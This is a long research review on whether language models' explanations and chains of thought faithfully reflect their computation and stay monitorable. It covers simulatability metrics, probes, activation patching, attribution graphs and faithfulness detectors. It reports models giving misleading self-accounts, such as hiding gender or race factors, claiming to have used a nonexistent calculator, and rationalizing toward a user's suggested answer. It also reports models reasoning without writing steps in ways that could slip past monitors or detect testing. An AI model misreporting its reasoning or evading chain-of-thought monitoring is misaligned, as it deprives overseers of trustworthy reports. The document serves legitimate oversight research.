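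*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover from December 5, 2026, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the need for written steps. The correlation doesn't establish that perplexity is the cause, since other things improve along with it, but developers work to lower perplexity anyway. If the relationship holds, ordinary progress will keep reducing the need for written steps.

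OpenAI also found that some changes to the architecture improve unwritten reasoning. draganover cites the looped transformer as an example, which is what the technology news outlet The Information reported Astra to be. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes this report. The company does say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was unintentional.

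OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model that can reason without writing may still write its reasoning down. But OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

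Redwood Research thought that three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to work out whether it was being tested, but probably not to make complex long-term plans. That is much less reassuring at 40 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful for misbehavior that requires long reasoning. The length required varies by model and task, so developers would have to measure it again for each new model.

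## Whether an explanation helps predict the model's other answers

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, more of their explanations will play no part in producing the answer. Such an explanation can still be accurate, and one way to check is to test whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. For example, someone who knows why a lending model rejected one applicant should be able to predict its decision on a similar one.

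### Eagles and penguins

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is right.

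An explanation can fail to predict the model's other answers without being false. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't often eat pork. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no.

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions, ten for each explanation in the main experiment.
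3. People judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each new question. The researchers drop the questions for which it implies nothing.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the ones people inferred.

This gives two measures:

precision = (answers that match the reader's inference) / (questions for which the explanation implies an answer)

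generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of those questions)

If the explanation implies an answer to six of the ten questions and the model gives that answer to five, precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. Generality is higher when the explanation applies to more varied questions. For example, "all birds can fly" applies to penguins, sparrows and ostriches, so it is more general than "eagles have strong wings", which applies to little besides eagles.

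On yes-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Whether the explanation came before or after the answer made little difference. Chen and colleagues consider these figures low, since guessing would get about half right. Guessing may be too low a baseline, though, because the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. A reader who knew the right answers might have predicted the models almost as well without the explanations.

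People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations of the same question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Each precision score came from only about six questions, so a modest correlation could have been missed. Still, the result is no reason to expect that training models to write explanations people like will make the models easier to predict.

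To check that precision is a meaningful measure, the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. But they used only questions the model had answered correctly, so every forced explanation argued for a wrong answer. Precision would also have fallen if it measured only whether an explanation was false.

### Prediction with and without the explanation

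Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers would have done without the explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. In their experiment, the observer is another language model. It sees one case and the tested model's answer, then predicts the tested model's answer to a similar case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

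NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations closed 30% of the gap between the observer's original accuracy and perfect prediction. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their jobs. In these, the second case is another record that differs from the first in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five observers predicted the answers of 18 models, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives percentages for five of the models. The last column is the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after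 reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

Very small models did worst, but above a modest size, scores showed no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B scored highest. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation in the final response helped observers more than the chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

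This design partly addresses Madsen and colleagues' objection to simulatability, that people may predict a model's answers from their knowledge of the world instead of from its explanation. Whatever the observer already knows should help it in both conditions. The tasks are also so hard that knowing the right answer helps little. GPT-5.2 matched the recorded outcome only about two-thirds of the time.

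But part of the gain came from correcting the observers' bias toward predicting that a changed case would produce a changed answer. When the tested model's answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. A firm defense of the first answer might reduce these errors even if the explanation were inaccurate.

Better observers also gained less from explanations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, which closes 34% of the gap to perfect accuracy, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, which closes 23%. NSG therefore depends on the observer and the set of cases as well as the model, and a model's score means little without them.

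NSG also varied widely between tasks, at 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. All the Gemma 3 models had negative scores on the dilemmas, including −30.4% for the 12B model.

### Explanations that mislead

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle of not taking active measures to harm others.

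The researchers then swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Both models chose to swerve. Neither explanation had mentioned gender, and anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain both, but asking each version many times would have shown whether it did.

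Another case is closer to the loan example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman who was otherwise the same. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the case doesn't show which mattered.

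In the income dataset, changing race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing education did. Mayne and colleagues infer that most failures come from the difficulty of describing how a relevant feature affects the answer, rather than from hiding social bias. This fits the averages, but a few serious cases of hidden bias would barely change them.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers are wrong after reading it, which happened in about 6% to 15% of cases. The name is too strong for some of these cases, because the definition also covers explanations that merely failed to help observers who would have been wrong anyway.

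Some models also give inconsistent answers, which no one could predict from an explanation of a single answer. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B the same questions many times and calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always predicted its most common answer. That observer would have an NSG of 77.8% and be wrong about 6% of the time. Inconsistency could account for some of the 7.4% of Qwen3-32B's explanations that were "highly misleading", but not for most of the actual observers' errors, since they were wrong about 19% of the time.

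### Explanations borrowed from other models

An explanation could help an observer just by pointing out what matters in the task. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her salary and position were low for her age and education. In the second case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when they used its own explanation and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

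That example is unusually clean. The table shows the averages for the top three models in each family.

| Family | NSG, own explanation (%) | NSG, borrowed explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |

A model's own explanation helped observers more than a borrowed one in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Self-explanations therefore contain something specific to the model. But borrowed explanations achieved 88–95% of the gain from the model's own, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model.

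Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using questions about short passages. Llama 3's chain of thought raised an observer's accuracy at predicting Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, and two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. One chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. From this, the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, but the same fact about the passage would help predict any careful reader's answer.

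Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged access, and conclude that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't test that, because the borrowed explanation came from a model explaining its own answer, not from one that had studied the other model's behavior. An outsider who had seen thousands of GPT-5.2's predictions might also have noticed how much weight it gives to time at the company.

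In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about their own behavior during training. A model might not even need such facts. If training has taught it to associate a short time at a company with leaving, that association could lead it both to predict that an employee will leave and to give that reason afterward. The explanation would be correct even though the model had not observed how it reached its answer.

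### Summaries and medical advice

Most of these experiments use questions with two possible answers. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer responses. Because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, they split each explanation into separate points and checked how many held for the model's response to a new input. For example, if a model says that it includes the key event and relevant quotations, its summary of another article should contain both.

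People judged the results for GPT-4 Turbo on news summaries and on suggestions in reply to medical questions. The ranges cover explanations written before and after the response.

| Task | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81–0.89 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.51–0.59 | 0.20–0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better on tasks that require a skill than on tasks that require knowledge. The researchers' prompts may have produced much of this difference. For summaries, they told the model to describe its approach abstractly and not mention the topic, and an explanation such as "include the key event" would fit almost any summary by any model. For medical questions, they asked for specific details and recommendations, which are much easier to get wrong. They also didn't include a comparison without explanations.

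The medical results have two problems of their own. GPT-4 Turbo, which also split the explanations into points, did so correctly only 57% of the time. And good medical advice should change with small details, so a person with chest pain during exercise might need different advice after mentioning a new high-caffeine supplement, even if the first explanation was accurate.

### Whether explanations help people

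Most of the observers so far have been language models. In another 2026 study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared two language models with 28 people. They used yes-no questions and varied how they made the related ones. In some versions, language models wrote the new questions freely. In others, the researchers made pragmatic changes, which alter what the wording implies or takes for granted:

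- They changed a quantity, from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"
- They replaced a word, as when "a car" becomes "a sports car".
- They added background facts to the question.
- They changed an assumption, for example by giving France a president instead of a king.

Explanations raised the weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15 points. People's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

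Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help both people and language models predict a model's other answers. For people, the evidence that explanations increase confidence is much stronger than the evidence that they improve predictions. The language models' gains may also be inflated, because the models could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model was right on 40.5% of the questions with added facts, below the 50% expected by chance, so some of its improvement probably came from guessing more often.

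The participants' comments show how a convincing explanation can lead to a wrong prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

### Which questions to ask

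The choice of related questions affected the results as much as the explanations did. Without explanations, people predicted 82% of answers correctly when the related question changed only a quantity, and 36% when it changed an assumption. Explanations also helped most on different kinds of questions for the weaker and the stronger language model. A developer could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

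If the new question is too similar to the original, the observer can predict the same answer again. If it is too different, the explanation may not contain enough information. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what the model believes about dollar bills. A wrong prediction would come from the observer's missing knowledge, not from a fault in the explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' tests of one model, NSG fell as the new case became less like the original.

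Records with a fixed list of features are also a fairly easy test, because the prompt explicitly asks the model for the most important of about ten named features. The causes of odd behavior in ordinary use are harder to guess. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes code that returns a random number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. Misleading parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 responses after "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b".

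Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain behavior of this kind. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. So the gains that Mayne and colleagues reported may not carry over to the strange cases where people most need an explanation.

### Predicting an answer without knowing its cause

An explanation can predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Suppose a lending model decides entirely by zip code but gives low income as its reason for rejecting applicants. If income and zip code would lead to the same decision for 90 of 100 applicants, the explanation predicts those 90 decisions correctly. Only the other ten, such as a high earner rejected for living in a poor area, would show that the explanation is false.

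Limiting tests to realistic cases can leave few applicants whose position and salary don't match. Mayne and colleagues criticize an earlier method for inventing an executive with a very low salary, because no such person appears in the data. Unrealistic cases can confuse a model, but researchers need mismatched cases to find out whether it is responding to position or salary.

An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict the model's answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights describe its computation completely, yet no person could use them to predict an answer. When given one dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. That may have been true, but a test that compares single answers cannot confirm it.

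An explanation that accurately predicts a model's answers is enough for many purposes. An auditor who wants to know which requests a model will refuse, for example, can use an accurate rule whether or not the model follows it internally. *Self-CTRL* (2026) judges explanations by how well they predict, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) and *Self-CTRL* both use prediction to train models to explain themselves better. But a rule that is only correlated with the real cause can fail without warning when the correlation breaks, as when a lender expands into a city where income and zip code are no longer correlated. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about a model's behavior, not about its internal computation. Claims about the computation have to be checked against the model's internal activity.

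## Comparing written reasoning with internal activity

Researchers who have a model's weights can record and change its hidden states while it writes. They can therefore look for the calculation that a rationale describes, instead of inferring it from edits to the text. The main difficulty is that a hidden state can contain information the model never uses.

### Reading and changing hidden states

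In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Suppose the model then explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers can check in several ways whether its computation used Texas as an intermediate step.

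A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's hidden states, such as the state where a city is located. They would run the model on prompts about many cities and record the hidden state h at one layer and position. They would then train a matrix W and a vector b so that the largest entry of Wh + b corresponds to the state where each city is located. If the probe also works for cities outside its training set, the hidden states contain that information in a form that a linear function can read.

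A lens turns a hidden state into words. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to the output of a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. If "Texas" scores highly there, the model has probably retrieved it. Pan and colleagues describe research that used a related tool, Patchscopes, and found that models represent the connecting fact when they combine two facts, but not when they take a shortcut from the question to the answer.

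Neither method shows that the model used "Texas" to reach "Austin". To test that, researchers change the hidden state. In activation patching, they copy part of the state from another run, such as one about Oakland, into this one and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the state to push it in one direction, for example toward "yes".

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
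|---|---|---|
| Probe | The hidden state contains the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Lens | The hidden state already favors certain words | Whether those words lead to the answer |
| Patching or steering | Changing the state changes the output | Whether the change disturbed something else |
| Attribution graph | A likely route from the input to the output | Whether the simplified model behind the graph matches the real one |

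### What a successful probe may be reading

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carried digits in the open model Olmo-3-7B as it added numbers of up to six digits. The carries could be decoded from its hidden states with probes. If the model used this information, switching a carry from 0 to 1 should raise the next digit by one and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Steering along the probes' directions did not have this effect. Patching failed on all 64 test pairs, and a method that learns which part of a state to swap succeeded on 12.5% of them at best.

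Dalton points out that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place, but the probes may also have computed the carries themselves. Whether two digits produce a carry depends mostly on whether they add up to at least 10, and a linear classifier can add two numbers and compare the total with a threshold. A probe could therefore detect carries from a hidden state that stored only the digits.

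When a probe can read an answer from a model's hidden state, it may only be detecting the next word the model will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which the rationale names several candidates before choosing one. They recorded the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. The probe for the wrong candidate was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance), and the probe for the final answer 22.1% (18.6% by chance). The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 86% one token before.

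This result does not hold everywhere. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions from MMLU, the final answer was much easier to read from its internal activity than the next candidate was. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they cannot say which change made the difference.

### Answers that are available early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from the first part of its chain of thought:

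- A probe reads the hidden states for everything written so far.
- Forced answering cuts the chain short, as in Lanham and colleagues' test.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text. It names the answer the model has settled on, or reports that the text does not yet show one.

Researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

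On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the chain, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the trends, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against the fraction of the chain completed and averaged the difference between the slopes. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 85% to 95% while the monitor's rose from 30% to 90%, the difference would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

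| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is strong for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, which still shows about half as large a difference on GPQA as on MMLU. The measure also does not capture a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout, the score would be zero, even though the text always revealed less than the hidden states.

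A forced answer shows only that the model can answer at that point, and the model may compute the answer only when forced to. The probe reads states that the model produced before it was asked for an answer, but cannot show that the model could use the information in them. Because both methods succeed early on MMLU, the answer was very probably available to the model from the start.

Boppana and colleagues call the text after that point performative, meaning the model keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. In one example, a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

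But a model may still change an answer that a probe can already detect. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 worked through the choices. The model then identified the question as being about Python 3, where the syntax differs from Python 2, and switched to another option. Some of the text that appears performative may therefore serve to check the answer.

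The team also asked whether changes of mind in the text reflect changes inside the model. They had Gemini mark each point where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others. The difference is real but too small to support the abstract's statement that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. Harder questions could also produce both wavering confidence and more changes of mind, without either causing the other.

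The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe as at other times. This did not happen on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS the written change tended to come before the shift in the probe. The patterns also varied with the window size, so researchers cannot yet use a written "wait" to tell when something changed inside the model.

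Much of the text seems unnecessary for the answer, even on hard questions. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 80% confidence preserved 97% of its accuracy on GPQA and saved half the tokens. On MMLU, a 95% threshold preserved as much accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing.

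### Answers computed along the way

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the model how to write out the steps, as in "B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer, and recorded the first position where any layer's probe was more than 90% accurate. The test problems contained no sums from the training set, so the probes could not rely on memorized results.

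Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its steps, the best probe identified the value of B 50.5% of the time and the value of A 17.9% of the time. The figure for A probably reflects guessing the most common digit, because five of the nine models tested scored exactly 17.8%. Probe accuracy for each value passed 90% only around when the model wrote that value down. All nine models showed this pattern. When a problem included a variable that the answer did not need, no probe for its value exceeded 44% accuracy, so the model may never have calculated it.

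Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test what caused the model's answer. They inserted hidden states from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the model gave the other problem's answer. It often did when they patched the last written steps, but patching the question had little effect. The model therefore took its answer from the recent steps rather than from anything it had worked out while reading the question.

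The researchers kept the written steps fixed during patching, so the test cannot show whether hidden states from the question influenced the content of those steps, and they leave that issue out of their study. Their finding that the chain is faithful to the answer is well supported for these problems. But each problem has only one sensible set of steps, and the examples set the format, so a model has little opportunity to misdescribe its method.

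### How far difficulty explains the difference

The two results are consistent if they depend on whether the model can find the answer in a single pass, as it often can with a recalled fact but may not with an answer that depends on intermediate results. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a direct comparison. The researchers trained probes on the last token before the reasoning began, using four kinds of two-option question. The table gives the probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, for the larger model in each of the two families tested. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

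| Task | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy without / with steps (%) | AUC | Qwen 2.5 7B: accuracy without / with steps (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 / 87.8 | 0.999 | 75.2 / 87.0 | 1.000 |
| Social judgments | 89.8 / 88.6 | 0.996 | 87.0 / 86.4 | 0.998 |
| Sports facts | 77.8 / 89.0 | 0.956 | 79.6 / 87.0 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 / 89.6 | 0.878 | 78.4 / 88.6 | 0.778 |

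For Gemma, the written steps helped more on tasks where the probe predicted the answer less accurately beforehand. Qwen is an exception on anachronisms, where the steps raised accuracy by almost 12 points even though the probe predicted the eventual answer perfectly. Its hidden states apparently contained information that it did not use when answering directly.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which flipped answers more often than steering in random directions did. The models then gave reasons that supported the steered answers. One, for example, claimed that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same kind of rationalization when they steered reasoning models' decisions about whether to use a tool. The steering changed those decisions in 7% to 79% of cases.

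Cox and colleagues take their results as evidence that the models had often committed to an answer before reasoning. But they applied the steering at every token the models wrote, so it shows that the direction affects answers during the reasoning, not that the state before the first step had already fixed the outcome. "Leaning" also describes the models' early state better than "commitment", because their answers could still change. On anachronisms, where the probe was nearly perfect, replacing the reasoning with a misleading version reversed more than half of each model's correct answers.

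Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. A model with dozens of layers might well manage 1 + 2 + 3 in one pass. The models in Kudo and colleagues' experiment may have put off the calculation because the examples showed that steps would follow. The probes also differed. Kudo and colleagues' probes read one token at a time, an approach that failed in Boppana and colleagues' setting, so they could have missed information spread across several tokens.

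The point at which a probe can detect a decision can also vary between similar decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as predicting from the text alone. At the end it was 0.976, though the paper warns that the probe may then be reading a conclusion the model has just written. Esakkiraja and colleagues, by contrast, could sometimes detect the decision to use a tool before the model wrote its first word of reasoning.

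### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. An attribution graph starts from the output and traces back which internal features contributed to it. Lindsey and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They train a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the feed-forward blocks. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas.
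2. For a given prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from it.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output, and discard the minor ones.
4. They group features with similar meanings by hand, which gives a simple diagram.
5. They suppress or swap those groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

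For the Dallas prompt, the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento", so an explanation that mentioned Texas would be accurate. It would be incomplete, though, because the graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin.

The model's account of its arithmetic is less accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that 36 + 59 is 95, and when asked how, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other looks up the last digit, which is 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95. The explanation is right that the model combined the 6 and the 9, but the graph shows no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations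 in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

In three other cases, the model wrote out reasoning before its answer. In one, it found the square root of 0.64 by computing the square root of 64, as its text said. In another, it needed cos(23423), which it cannot calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers conclude that it was probably guessing, though their method could have missed a calculation.

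In the last case, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model still had to compute cos(23423) and then multiply it by 5. The graph shows that it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.) Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the suggested answer made the model's steps lead to the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion made the model reconsider its answer, but it always returned to the correct one.

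This is stronger evidence than a hint test provides, because the researchers found the false intermediate value and the calculation that produced it. They did not learn why the model used the user's answer, because the graphs do not explain how attention patterns form.

The cases show what can happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes. They also had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine problem before they looked. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and newer models may do arithmetic differently.

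### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

Looking inside a model would be less necessary if a careful reader could pick out the steps that determined its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, from September 2026, tested whether this is possible by comparing judgments of each step's importance with measurements of it. The researchers had the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's advantage is that rate after the step minus the rate before it.

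In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, it checked the problem setup, and the rate did not change. The second time, it checked the coordinates of point A and found a wrong sign, and the rate rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls a step consequential if it almost certainly changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps were consequential when Qwen3-1.7B solved math problems without its reasoning mode. Language models asked to find these steps did better than chance but far worse than the measurements would allow. Training them on the task helped mainly with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in responses with wrong answers, but only 8–16% in responses with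 right ones. Some of that gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

The method uses what the model would have written next as its standard of truth, so it needs no access to hidden states. But if a model would have calculated 0.24 × 0.3 anyway, the step that does so has an advantage of zero, even if the answer depends on it. For the same reason, the paper goes too far when it says that larger models and reasoning modes do better because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". It infers this from high success rates at the first step, but someone about to do a long multiplication may be nearly certain to get it right without yet knowing the answer.

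### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from internal trajectories

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (October 2026) tried to automate the comparison with a detector called VERITAS. It uses a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden state in one layer would affect the model's later output and expresses the result as words. The detector divides a chain of thought into five phases and tracks which words the hidden states are closest to in each layer and phase. In faithful chains, the states stayed closer to words that refer back to the question, such as "text", "provided" and "statement".

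Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. The best alternative methods averaged 65.5% and 64.4%, respectively. VERITAS's highest and lowest results were both with Llama: 88.4% on chains written in response to misleading hints and 62.1% on difficult biomedical questions.

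However, most of these hidden states come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. Ten models wrote the chains in the hint dataset, and four wrote those in the other datasets. The researchers then ran the finished texts through Qwen or Llama and recorded the hidden states. Except where Llama processed its own text, the detector measures how one model processes another's text, so it cannot detect a calculation that the original model performed without writing it down.

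The labels have a similar limitation. In the hint dataset, every chain ends in the hinted answer, and a chain is labeled faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, so a detector can succeed by recognizing how such acknowledgments are worded. VERITAS did much better on this task than language models that judged the text directly, but those models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Human experts labeled the chains in the other four datasets, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgments of faithfulness applies there.

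A better test would use reasoning chains from models with public weights and label them using interventions like those in the cosine problem. If a detector could then identify the chain in which the model worked backwards from 4, without access to the suggestion, it would be responding to the computation and not just to the text.

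## Whether models can observe and learn to report their own computation

VERITAS and similar detectors examine a model from the outside. A model explaining its own answer has an advantage, at least in principle, because it can still use the hidden states from when it picked the answer. Researchers have tested whether models use this information and have tried to train models to explain themselves more faithfully.

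### What counts as privileged access

Privileged access, a term from the philosophy of mind, is the ability to learn about one's own workings more reliably than an outside observer with equal resources could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice in themselves without watching how they behave.

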